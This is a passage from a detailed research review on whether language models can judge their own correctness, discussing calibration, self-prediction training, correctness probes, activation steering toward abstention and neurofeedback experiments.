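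### Timing, signal and task

These results seem to conflict, but the studies measured different things:

| Study | When confidence was measured | Signal | What was controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moran and Whiting | Before an answer | Yes or no | Confidence and accuracy of other models |
| Ashuach and colleagues | Before an answer | Probes on activations | Disputed questions only |
| Jeripity Venkata | After a contradicting document | Rating from 1 to 5 | Fame of the subject |
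| Zhang and colleagues | After a full solution | Stated probability | Success of three other models |

Timing explains much of the difference, because only a judgement made after an attempt can use evidence from it. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of tasks from a graduate economics exam without solving them. They recognised the hardest tasks, but otherwise their ratings barely tracked their own success. This matches what Moran and Whiting found for judgements made before an answer. The reasoning models that solved problems first are an exception because they could use evidence from the attempt, which also explains why Zhang and colleagues found a clear signal after the answer.

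Timing also affects the contrast between facts and mathematics. Ashuach and colleagues read the activations at the last token of the question. A factual answer followed within 32 tokens, so the model had probably already begun to recall it. A mathematical solution could run to 2,048 tokens, and an error near the end would not yet show in the activations. Their result shows that the model has no detectable advantage before it starts on a mathematical problem, but doesn't rule out one later in the solution.

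The type of signal also matters, because a trained probe can detect a weak difference in the activations that doesn't appear in the model's words. Token probabilities may keep more of this information than the words do. In experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, token probabilities predicted GPT-4o's abstentions much better than question difficulty did, though this result is about how the model used its confidence, not whether its answers were right.

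For factual questions, there is modest evidence that models have a private signal before they answer, and the evidence is stronger in their activations than in their words. For mathematics, there is no evidence of such a signal before the attempt. Confidence after an attempt is much more informative in both areas, but another model reading the attempt might predict correctness equally well, as Xiao and colleagues found when they trained models to predict each other's correctness.

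A single experiment could cover the missing comparisons. It would use 20 or more models to estimate accurately how hard each question is. Each model would state its confidence as a probability before and after answering. A second model of similar accuracy would then judge the same questions and answers in the same format. If the first model's confidence still helped predict whether it was correct after accounting for question difficulty and the second model's judgement, shared difficulty and the visible answer would be unlikely explanations.

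## Training models to predict their own correctness

A model may have information about its own correctness that it never expresses, because its training didn't reward it for doing so. Researchers can ask the model many questions, mark its answers and train it to predict the marks. This usually makes its predictions much better. But the marks are also a record of the model's past results, and an outsider could learn to predict its correctness from them too.

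### Predicting "I know"

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested an early version of this training on models with up to 52 billion parameters. They began by asking a model whether a finished answer was true, a method they called P(True). On short-answer tasks, the judgements improved when the prompt also included several other answers the model had sampled for the same question. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them, perhaps because smaller models make more obvious mistakes.

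The researchers then trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the question entered the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They added an output to the network and trained it to give the probability of "I know", which they called P(IK).

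The table shows the AUROC of P(IK) for the largest model after training on trivia alone and after training on all the listed tasks except the school mathematics problems.

| Task | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Completing a story passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

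Training on trivia carried over best to arithmetic, where the model may be able to judge a problem's difficulty from the size of the numbers. Calibration transferred badly. On the story passages, the trivia-trained model almost always gave low probabilities, and its Brier score of 0.43 was worse than the 0.25 it would have gotten by always answering 50%.

P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dated from 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers added a Wikipedia article containing the answer. They had trained it only on questions with no added context, so it had learned more than which topics were hard. However, anyone who could see the article would also have expected the model to do better.

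To check whether P(IK) measured only general difficulty, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, trained on different texts. On questions that only A answered correctly, A's average P(IK) was 46% and B's was 41%. On questions that only B answered correctly, A's average was 41% and B's was 48%. Difficulty shared by both models can't produce this crossover, but a learned record of past successes and failures can, because each model had trained on its own results.

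### The cross-training test

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) used cross-training: they fine-tuned one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first model's behaviour, using the same kind and number of examples. If the first model predicts its own behaviour on new tasks better than the second model does, it must be using something that the second could not learn from those examples.

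The questions were about the models' behaviour rather than their correctness. For example, a model had to name the second character of the answer it would give to a prompt, without writing the answer first. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. When the roles were reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% predicting itself, and Llama scored 36.6% predicting GPT-4o. More training examples did not close the gap.

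A comparison in one direction would have been hard to interpret, because one model may simply be the better predictor. Testing both directions allows a rough correction:

self-advantage = ½ × [(A on A − B on A) + (B on B − A on B)]

Here "B on A" is B's score when predicting A. If A predicts both targets better than B by the same amount, that lead raises the first difference and lowers the second, so it cancels out. Binder and colleagues' figures give a self-advantage of about 15 percentage points.

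For correctness, the corresponding figures are much smaller. Kadavath and colleagues had already trained both of their 12B models on both sets of results, and Xiao and colleagues did the same with several pairs of newer models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice academic questions. Applying the formula to their published AUROCs gives:

| Models | Answer visible | A's lead on A | B's lead on B | Self-advantage |
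|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues' A and B | No | 0.000 | 0.026 | 0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B | No | 0.031 | −0.006 | 0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B | No | −0.007 | 0.025 | 0.009 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B | No | −0.032 | 0.042 | 0.005 |
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B | Yes | 0.054 | −0.087 | −0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B | Yes | 0.001 | −0.029 | −0.014 |

Differences in ability between models matter most when the predicting model can see the answer. In that setting, Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama3-70B's correctness with an AUROC of 0.875, while Llama predicted its own with an AUROC of 0.788. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since Qwen answers 83.5% of the MMLU questions correctly and Llama answers 78.3%.

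When the answer is hidden, all four estimates slightly favour self-knowledge. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their correctness, and the estimated advantages are certainly too small to be useful. With roughly 3,500 test questions, the standard error of a single AUROC is about 0.01, so an advantage of this size is hard to distinguish from zero. But it would be consistent with the small advantage that probes showed on questions where two models disagreed.

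The contrast with Binder and colleagues' 15 points plausibly arises because a model can predict the second character of its answer by starting to work out the answer internally and reading off the character, but this does not reveal whether the answer is true. To judge that, the model can at best use how strongly it favours the answer, which Binder and colleagues suggest it could translate into a statement of confidence.

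A gap in a cross-training test also doesn't have to come from introspection. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that differences in training data or learning tendencies may be enough to change how well two models predict each other. For instance, a model trained on a lot of chemistry may represent chemistry questions in more detail and so learn more from a record of its own chemistry results.

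### No advantage in predicting the effect of an edit

Even for behaviour, models do not always predict themselves better than other models do. Binder and colleagues found no such advantage when models predicted whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change their answer. Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

In August 2026, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues extended the test to a much wider range of behaviour in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. An automated investigator searched model responses for unexpected behaviour, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30.

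The researchers turned such experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether an edit would change a behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 23,944 examples about themselves and, separately, on the same number about each other. The self-trained model did no better than the cross-trained one in either direction. All four trained models came close to or matched Claude Opus 4.8, which had no such training and saw only the transcript and the proposed edit.

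This is evidence against a large private advantage in predicting behaviour, but it doesn't test confidence in an answer. It also conflicts with a study by Li and colleagues, which found an advantage for the same two models when the edit was always the removal of a hint. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that the models need more data to learn the general patterns in such varied behaviour before any private signal can help.

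### A predictor trained on many models' records

If a model has little special insight into its own answers, other models' graded answers should help predict its correctness. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models, including its own. For each of the eight, this general predictor did better than a Qwen3-8B trained on that model's answers alone, by an average of 0.041 in AUROC. In predicting Qwen3-8B's own correctness, the general predictor had an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for the version trained only on Qwen3-8B's answers.

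The comparison matched the total amount of training, so the general predictor saw about eight times as many examples as each specialised one. It was also a copy of Qwen3-8B, so any private signal about its own answers would have been available to it. The result therefore shows that other models' records help, but it does not rule out a private signal.

Most of what the general predictor learned applied to models in general. Its training data did not include Phi-3-mini, yet it reached an AUROC of 0.876 on that model, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own record. In a version that saw only the question and the chosen option, removing the name of the answering model lowered the AUROC slightly, from 0.852 to 0.847. After training on MMLU, the general predictor also ranked answers to TriviaQA questions as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA, but its calibration error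 was much higher (0.105 against 0.023).

### Rewarding agreement between answers and self-reports

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) trained the self-report directly. They used two separate conversations for each trivia question, asking the model for the answer in one (the direct question) and whether it knew the answer in the other (the meta question). The model could not see its reply from the other conversation, so it could not justify an answer it had already given.

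The reward was one point for a right answer plus one point for a self-report that matched the result. Without the point for a right answer, a model could earn full marks by answering every question wrong and always reporting that it did not know the answer.

Ordinary training methods adjust a network by tracing how each weight affected one output, which is difficult when the reward depends on two separate conversations. Park and colleagues instead used an evolution strategy. They made many copies of the model, added different random noise to the weights of each, and scored every copy on the paired questions. Then they updated the original:

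new weights = old weights + α × average of (standardised reward × noise)

Here α sets the step size. The weights move in the direction of noise that produced above-average rewards and away from noise that produced below-average rewards. The procedure then repeats from the new weights.

| Model | Type-2 d' before | Type-2 d' after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.20 | 0.93 | 42.9% | 41.9% |
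| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 1.02 | 35.7% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 | 0.94 | 50.4% | 60.7% |
| Gemma3 4B | 0.04 | 0.92 | 46.5% | 55.6% |
| Llama3.2 3B | 0.20 | 0.89 | 53.7% | 55.6% |

The trained models reached about the same level as GPT-5.2 (0.94) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.95), which the researchers had not trained this way. Gemini 3 Flash scored only 0.68, although its self-reports matched its results on 90.7% of questions. It answered 92.7% of questions correctly, so its self-reports would have matched more often if it had always said yes.

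Type-2 d' varies with how readily a model says yes, although Park and colleagues describe it as controlling for bias. The improvement does not depend on that measure, however. When the probabilities of "yes" and "no" served as confidence, all three trained Qwen models reached an AUROC of about 0.75, up from 0.60 for the 3B model. Accuracy rose in four of the five models, which complicates a comparison before and after training. In the smallest Qwen model, though, type-2 d' rose by 0.73 while accuracy fell slightly.

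The training also helped in a new format, in which a single prompt let the 3B model either answer or say "I don't know". The share of questions on which its choice matched its knowledge rose from 59.9% to 78.1%. Park and colleagues trained the models only on English trivia, but they also report gains on other question sets and in other languages.

### Better reporting or a learned record

These gains have two possible explanations. Training may have made the model better at reporting an internal signal it could already detect. Or the model may have learned which kinds of questions it tends to get right or wrong.

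A record of how often the model gets each kind of question right can be enough to produce a gain of this size. In the example of a model that gets 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones right, confidence based only on difficulty had an AUROC of 0.81. Confidence based only on the model's strong and weak subjects could do equally well.

Many transfer tests can't separate the explanations, because a translated question keeps its topic and its famous names, and a new prompt format leaves the question unchanged. A new set of questions on very different subjects is a better test, but general cues to difficulty may still apply.

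Park and colleagues' test with invented facts is more informative. They first taught the 1.5B Qwen model half of the question-and-answer pairs in a collection about fictional events, which raised its accuracy on the collection to about 52%. They then trained its self-reports on ordinary trivia. On the fictional questions, its type-2 d' rose from 0.20 to 0.65 (an AUROC of about 0.68 if confidence is normally distributed). The self-report training included no results from these questions, so the model could not have memorized which ones it got right.

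This is the strongest evidence here that training improved how the model turns the signal into a report. But the signal may have been familiarity with the question, as in Reder and Ritter's arithmetic experiment, rather than recall of the answer. The model had already seen the wording of the questions it was taught.

### Changing what the model knows

A stricter test would finish the self-report training first and change the model's knowledge afterwards. The researcher could then ask for confidence without any further training on self-reports. Three kinds of change would help to separate the possible sources of confidence:

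| Change after the self-report training | Learned record | Familiar question | Recalled answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teach new questions with their answers | No change | Higher confidence | Higher confidence |
| Show new questions without answers | No change | Higher confidence | No change |
| Teach new questions with false answers | No change | Higher confidence | Higher confidence, though wrong |

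The questions in each group should match in topic and style. A group left out of the extra training would show whether that training had changed the model's confidence in general.

Two studies of behaviour suggest that self-reports can follow such changes. Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's behaviour, with no new examples of self-prediction. On new prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

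Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change if part of the prompt were missing. The training labels described the original model, but the model's behaviour drifted during training. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation fitted the new behaviour 79% of the time for hints in academic questions, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. In these runs, the researchers also penalised the model for departing from its original behaviour. Without the penalty, its behaviour drifted further and its explanations fitted the original model better. Whether a model's predictions of its own correctness follow a change in its knowledge could therefore depend on how the researcher made the change.

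Neither study measured confidence in correctness. The false answers in the table show that this is different from having an answer. A model that has learned a false date can recall it as easily as a true one. Its report may match its internal signal perfectly and still express confidence in a wrong answer, because the signal indicates only that the model has an answer.

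## Confidence signals inside the network

If a model can recall a false date as easily as a true one, the two may look alike in its activations as well as in its reports. The two main ways to find out are to train a probe to read a signal from the activations, or to change the signal with activation steering and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

### Reading a signal and changing it

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, h. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

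probability that the answer is right = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

The researcher chooses the weights w and the constant b to fit questions on which the model's results are known, then tests the probe on new questions. Steering instead adds a fixed list of numbers v, called a direction, to the activations while the model runs:

new h = h + α × v

Here α sets the strength of the push.

A probe can read signals that the model never uses. Suppose two of the numbers in h are usually high when the model answers correctly, but only the first affects whether the model abstains. A probe could predict correctness from the second number alone, yet changing that number would not affect abstention. To discover this, a researcher has to change the number and check whether the model's abstentions change.

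### Correctness probes and the recall objection

Several groups have found information related to correctness in activations. Ashuach and colleagues cite Ferrando and colleagues (2024) for evidence that models represent whether they recognise an entity, such as a person named in the question. They also cite Tamoyan and colleagues (2025), who used simple linear probes to predict whether a model would recall a fact correctly. Zhang and colleagues (2025; not the group that compared confidence at equal difficulty) used probes in reasoning models to check intermediate steps and to predict, before the model wrote an answer, whether it would be right.

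A model can recognise a name without knowing the fact being asked about. Probes applied during a model's reasoning have a different problem, because the model has already written part of a solution and any competent reader could spot a calculation that doesn't add up. To measure how much the activations add, a researcher would need to compare the probe with a classifier given only the text.

Chi and colleagues make a more general objection in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025). They divide a model's false statements into two kinds. Unassociated errors have no basis in what the model learned, as when it invents a birthplace for someone it learned nothing about. Associated errors come from misleading connections in the training text, as when it names Sydney as the capital of Australia because the two names often appear together. Chi and colleagues find that the model produces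 associated errors in much the same way as it recalls true facts. They conclude that activations mainly show whether the model is recalling something, true or false.

A probe that detects only recall can still get a high score if most of the errors are unassociated. Suppose the recall signal is equally strong for every recalled answer and equally weak for every invented one:

| | Recall signal | Test 1 | Test 2 |
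|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | Strong | 60 | 60 |
| Associated errors | Strong | 10 | 30 |
| Unassociated errors | Weak | 30 | 10 |
| AUROC of the probe | | 0.875 | 0.625 |

The probe and the model's accuracy are the same in both tests, and only the mix of errors differs. The AUROC would be 0.5 in either test if it were computed on recalled answers alone. A single score for a correctness probe is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports what kinds of error the model made.

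Even so, a recall signal would give a model some information about its own memory. It could distinguish between two equally obscure botanists when the model had learned the birth year of only one. It would fail to detect misconceptions, which are often the errors a user most needs to catch.

Some wrong answers may leave other signs inside the network. Ashuach and colleagues cite Orgad and colleagues (2025), who found that a model can represent the right answer internally while giving a wrong one. Orgad and colleagues also found that information about truth is concentrated in particular tokens, so a probe that reads other tokens could miss it. Chi and colleagues' argument is strongest for errors where the model has learned nothing that conflicts with its answer.

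### Steering a model towards answering or abstaining

None of these probes shows that a model acts on the signal. Kumaran and colleagues tested this in Phase 3 of their abstention study, using Gemma 3 27B because they needed access to the activations. As in Phase 2, the model could choose one of four answers or a fifth option to abstain. They built the steering direction as follows:

1. Take questions that Gemma answered correctly in Phase 2, and calculate the margin for each: the probability of its best answer minus the probability of abstaining.
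2. Select 25 questions from the 75 with the largest margins and 25 from the 75 with the smallest, so that each group has a similar mix of chosen options.
3. Average the activations at the last token of the prompt within each group.
4. Subtract the small-margin average from the large-margin one. The result is the high-confidence direction, and its reverse is the low-confidence direction.

The researchers then added one of these directions to the activations at a single layer while Gemma answered 500 other questions. The added vector was small, between 1.5% and 6% of the usual size of the activations.

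Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions. The strongest steering toward low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%, averaged over layers 30 to 40. The questions were worded identically in every condition, so surface cues can't explain the difference. Kumaran and colleagues report no test with a random direction, but a general disturbance would be unlikely to raise abstention when steering one way and lower it when steering the other.

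Steering affected how often Gemma answered much more than how well it chose which questions to answer. Accuracy on answered questions was 59.2% when it abstained most and 53.7% when it abstained least. If it answered all the questions from the first case again in the second, about 51% of the additional answers were right. This is expected when the same steering direction is added on every question, because that shifts the criterion for answering without adding information about any particular answer.

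### What the mediation result shows

Kumaran and colleagues also used mediation analysis, which divides an effect between possible intermediate steps. Steering might redistribute confidence, raising the probability of the best answer relative to abstaining, or it might change the policy, so that the model abstains more or less often at the same level of confidence. They estimated each pathway by multiplying the effect of steering on the intermediate step by the effect of that step on abstention.

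Redistributed confidence accounted for −0.55 of the total effect of −0.82 (67.1%), and changed policy accounted for −0.22 (26.2%). A direct effect of −0.32 remained. The three parts add up to more than the total because the statistical model is not linear. Adjusting for question difficulty raised the share for redistributed confidence to about 71%.

The first pathway is difficult to separate from the decision itself. Gemma always chose its most probable option, so it abstained when the margin, the probability of its best answer minus that of abstaining, was negative. The measure of redistributed confidence is the change in this same margin. If steering moves the best answer from 0.37 to 0.28 and abstaining from 0.25 to 0.33, the margin falls from 0.12 to −0.05 and the model abstains. The change in margin is a more detailed measurement of the decision, not an earlier event that caused it,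 so the 67.1% provides little evidence about whether a separate confidence signal came first.

The direction raises a similar concern, because the researchers also chose its 50 questions by their margins. It could partly represent a tendency to pick the fifth option, abstaining. That would also make the model seem less confident in its answers, since the five probabilities must add up to 1. If steering only raised the probability of abstaining from 0.25 to 0.45, the other four options would share 0.55 instead of 0.75, and a best answer at 0.37 would drop to 0.27.

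The direction probably contains more than that, though. In the large-margin group, the best answer had an average probability of 0.64 and abstaining had 0.12. In the small-margin group, the averages were 0.29 and 0.27. The best answer had about 73% of the probability not given to abstaining in the first group and 40% in the second, so the groups also differed in how strongly Gemma preferred one answer over the others.

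The same calculation on the steered runs would show whether steering changed that preference. Kumaran and colleagues rescaled the probabilities this way when they compared Phases 1 and 2, but they don't report it for steering. They could also check by building the direction from Phase 1, where the model couldn't abstain. They chose Phase 2 because they wanted the form of confidence the model uses when it can abstain. That is a sensible reason, but the choice makes confidence harder to separate from the preference.

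Gemma had answered all 50 questions correctly. This kept differences in accuracy out of the direction, but the direction was therefore not built to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The experiment is good evidence that something closely related to confidence affects abstention, but it is little evidence of how well that signal tracks correctness.

### What the activations contain beyond reported confidence

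Gemma's token-probability confidence and its stated confidence correlated at only 0.37, yet each helped predict when it would abstain. Kumaran and colleagues looked for a common source of both measures in Gemma's activations on about 2,000 questions from Phase 1. They examined the last token before the answer, when Gemma had processed all four options.

Probes of the activations at layer 37 explained 58% of the variation in token-probability confidence and 39% of the variation in stated confidence. Adding the other confidence measure to the activations improved these predictions by less than 0.3 percentage points. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that each measure captures only part of a richer internal signal.

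Part of this result is unavoidable, because later layers calculate the token probabilities from these activations, and a list of thousands of numbers will nearly always contain more information than a single confidence value. The additional information didn't help predict whether Gemma was right. A probe trained to do so reached an AUROC of 0.59, slightly below the 0.63 of token-probability confidence alone.

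After Kumaran and colleagues accounted for both confidence measures, the activations still predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.77. The part of the activations that predicted correctness added nothing further, with an AUROC of 0.51. The researchers leave open what the remaining signal is. It could be an assessment of whether any option fits the question, since the Phase 2 prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer.

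Probes at the end of the question, before the options appeared, predicted neither kind of confidence. The researchers take this as evidence that features of the question do not explain the signal. But the options have surface cues too. Another model wrote the wrong options, and one of them, for a question about who won an engineering award in 2010, was "Golden Gate". Any reader could rule that out, and a question with several such options would be easy for every model.

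Probes for token-probability confidence kept improving up to the last layer, where they explained 74% of the variation, while probes for stated confidence did best around layers 37 to 40 and then got worse. Kumaran and colleagues found in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* that a model computes its stated confidence automatically while answering, stores it in the activations near the answer and retrieves it when asked, according to the summary in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*. The stored values also explained differences in stated confidence that token probabilities did not.

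If so, the model could base a later confidence rating on this stored trace instead of judging the answer afresh. But the trace could reflect only how familiar the question seemed.

### Neurofeedback

In the experiments so far, the researchers read or changed the activations. Neurofeedback tests whether a subject can read or change its own activity. A person sees a score calculated from their brain activity, displayed for example as the size of a circle on a screen, and tries to change it without knowing what it measures.

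Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted the method for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. They chose a direction in the activations, measured how far each of a set of sentences moved the model along it, and turned the result into a label of 0 or 1. The prompt showed up to several hundred sentences with their labels. The model then did one of three tasks:

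- Reporting: predict the label of a new sentence.
- Explicit control: write a sentence that produces a given label.
- Implicit control: move the activations towards a given label while the experimenter supplies an unrelated sentence.

The sentences described moral or immoral behaviour. One direction separated the two kinds, while others captured the largest patterns of variation in the activations and mostly had no clear meaning. Models reported their labels more accurately with more examples. They did best on the moral direction and better on directions with a lot of variation than on those with little, but were much less accurate than an ideal observer with full access to the activations. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor and control only a small part of their internal activity, and call this part a "metacognitive space".

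Explicit control was much stronger than implicit control. Control was also imprecise. When a direction had a lot of variation, prompts aimed at other directions often affected it more than prompts aimed at it did.

A model could do much of this from the text alone. The labels came from its activations, which in turn came from the sentences, so another model could learn from the same examples that kind acts usually get a 1. Ji-An and colleagues did not claim that their method reveals abilities beyond ordinary learning from examples. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) extends the objection to implicit control. Even when the experimenter supplies the sentence, the activations may reflect the moral or immoral sentence that the model was preparing to write.

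Aoki and colleagues removed this clue by having the model repeat one fixed sentence 50 times. After each repetition, the model saw a score from 0 to 100, which it was supposed to maximise. A probe calculated the score from the model's activations, but the model was not told what the probe measured. For example, positive sentiment raised the score in one condition and lowered it in another. In a third, the scores were random.

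Aoki and colleagues tested four Llama and Qwen models on sentiment, morality and truth, comparing the two opposite scoring rules at the end of each session. Of 120 comparisons, 45 showed a statistically reliable difference in the expected direction, but every effect was small (below 0.5 standard deviations for the probe scores). In the sentiment experiment, the models' activations drifted towards the positive side even when the scores were random. The researchers conclude that the models showed no reliable control.

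The statistical tests corrected for the number of comparisons, so chance is unlikely to explain all 45 results, but the scores could. Once the activations are on the positive side, the model receives high scores under one rule and low scores under the other, and a conversation full of high scores may be a more positive text. This would fit with 24 of the 45 results coming from the sentiment experiment.

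The failure is not strong evidence that models lack this kind of control either. People in neurofeedback experiments practise for hours or days while their brains change, whereas these models had 50 turns and fixed weights. Each model also chose its most probable output every time, so there was little random variation to reveal what raised the score.

Changing the activations directly is a better test of reporting. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a test, in which Gemma and Llama models learned from labelled examples to classify which of their internal "beliefs" was dominant. When the researchers altered the internal state, the reported labels changed too. A model that relied only on patterns in the text should have kept the same labels. The result links the report to the internal state but doesn't by itself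 establish the second-order computation that Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel require.

None of these experiments used confidence as the target. Ji-An and colleagues suggest confidence judgements, error monitoring and wagering as future uses of their method. To test confidence, the examples would need to include questions that look equally difficult but differ in how confident the model is. Otherwise, the model could again learn the labels from the text.

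### Recordings in animals and the value of an intervention

Research on animals has gone through the same two steps. Kumaran and colleagues cite recordings by Kepecs and colleagues (2008) and by Kiani and Shadlen (2009), who reported that neurons in the parietal cortex represent confidence in a decision. Like probes, these recordings don't show whether the animal uses the signal. Disrupting monkeys' prefrontal cortex is the closest parallel to steering. Researchers can record only some of an animal's neurons and can't repeat a trial exactly, while with an open model they can read every activation and run the same question with and without a change. But the monkey experiments showed that confidence could change while performance on the task stayed the same. Phase 3 didn't establish this for Gemma, since steering also changed which questions it answered. Steering the model in Phase 1, where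 it had to answer every question, would show whether its answers stayed the same.

Behavioural tests can't rule out that a model is less confident and abstains more on the same questions because both depend on how hard those questions look. Interventions can rule this out, because the researcher changes only the activations and keeps the question the same, so any change in abstention must come from inside the network. However, the altered signal could itself be the model's estimate of how hard the question looks. A model that relied entirely on surface cues would also abstain more if a researcher raised that estimate.

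To connect the signal to correctness, the researcher could set the activations along the confidence direction to their average value on every question, which removes the differences between questions instead of pushing all the activations the same way. If Gemma then abstained about as often, but no longer more often on the questions it would have got wrong, its selective abstention must have depended on that signal. Running the test on questions of equal difficulty would show whether the signal contained anything besides difficulty.

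## Which assumptions of the human and animal tests fail for AI systems

Researchers can repeat a trial exactly with a language model, which makes models easier to study than people or animals, but other differences make the test results harder to interpret. Psychologists designed these tests for subjects that remember earlier trials, respond a little differently each time they see the same picture, and have usually not read about the tests.

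### What counts as one subject

In a study of people, researchers use the differences between participants to judge how far a result holds for people in general. Ten thousand trials with GPT-5 still come from a single subject. They measure that model under that prompt so precisely that even trivial differences become statistically significant. Servajean and Servajean therefore called a difference in the logarithm of the M-ratio practically significant only if its whole 95% interval lay outside the range from −0.05 to 0.05.

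It is also unclear what counts as the subject in a test of an AI system. The network's weights stay the same, but its behaviour depends on the prompt, the temperature and the amount of reasoning. Servajean and Servajean warn that such settings could change their results. Suppose a model's M-ratio varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.10, and 10,000 trials with one prompt measure the M-ratio for that prompt with a standard error of 0.02. If that result is used to estimate the model's average over all prompts, its standard error is about 0.10. Spreading the same 10,000 trials over ten prompts would lower it to about 0.04, so this problem is easy to fix.

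Adding models to a study helps less than adding people would, because models from one developer resemble each other. Ackerman's 17 models came from six companies, and the four from OpenAI were all biased against delegating.

*Position* (2025) raises a broader objection to giving AI systems psychological tests. Researchers choose and score the items using the responses of a human population, so a model's score may not measure the same trait as a person's. This is a serious problem for personality questionnaires, but it matters less for meta-d' or the type-2 AUROC, which compare a subject's confidence with the correctness of its own answers and don't use human norms. Researchers still can't assume that ratings, delegation and bets all measure one ability in a language model, since different models did well in Ackerman's two games.

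### What counts as a trial

People remember questions, so experimenters usually ask a person each question only once. They learn whether the answer was right, but not whether the person had an 80% or a 40% chance of getting it right. A language model can start each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, so an experimenter can ask it the same question 100 times and estimate its chance of answering correctly to within about 10 percentage points.

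This lets researchers calculate the best score a prospective judgement could reach, even on open questions, where d' is not available. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of success on half the questions and a 40% chance on the other half. Even if its confidence matched these chances exactly, it would reach an AUROC of only 0.71, because whether each answer is correct still depends on random sampling. A score of 0.68 would then be close to the best possible. The same score would be poor on questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right. The limit doesn't apply to judgements made after the answer, which can use the answer itself.

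Repeated trials are an advantage of testing models, but running 100 questions 100 times still covers only 100 questions. Starting a new conversation for each trial removes the effects of fatigue and practice, but it also removes the record of earlier trials that people use to adjust their confidence. Servajean and Servajean suggest presenting sentences in batches to see whether this changes a model's ratings.

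### What the subject has already learned

An experimenter who trains a monkey can know which test images have brought it rewards. Nobody has such a record for a language model, and its training text probably includes papers that describe opt-out tests. Withholding feedback achieves much less than it does with animals, because by the time of the test a model has already learned most of what it knows about when to decline.

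Ackerman accepts that some developers may have trained their models to know which kinds of question they are bad at. He doubts that this explains all his results, because models from several developers succeeded, and they did as well on obscure facts, which developers are unlikely to have prepared them for. However, a model that was generally cautious about obscure subjects would also succeed on obscure facts.

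Experimenters can make prior learning less useful by using arbitrary labels. Singh and colleagues did this with Ji-An and colleagues' neurofeedback task, in which a Llama model learned from examples to predict labels that a probe derived from the model's own activations. They shuffled the "moral" and "immoral" labels before training the probe. The probe still defined a direction in the activations, but that direction no longer matched the meaning of the sentences. Llama's accuracy dropped almost to what it would have achieved by always giving the more common label.

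They also tested labels based on the largest pattern of variation in the activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the initial representations of the words, before any layer had processed them, predicted these labels at least as well as Llama did. Llama could therefore have succeeded on the original task without access to its internal state. The drop with shuffled labels doesn't prove that Llama lacks such access, since even a system that can monitor meaningful directions might find an arbitrary one hard to report.

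For confidence, the nearest equivalent is to test models on invented facts. This controls what a model knows about the answers, but it can't remove what the model has already learned in general about which questions look hard.

### Where the variation comes from

Signal detection theory assumes that the same stimulus produces different evidence each time. In principle, a language model computes the same token probabilities whenever it receives the same text. If it always picks the most probable token, it gives the same answer and the same rating. d' and meta-d' can still be calculated, but the theory's two evidence distributions then describe how the questions differ from each other rather than noise inside the model.

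Repeating questions at this setting adds no information. If a model classifies 84 of 100 sentences correctly, the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, however often the experimenter repeats the sentences. Counting 100 repetitions of each sentence as 10,000 separate trials would give a standard error of 0.37 points, which is far too small.

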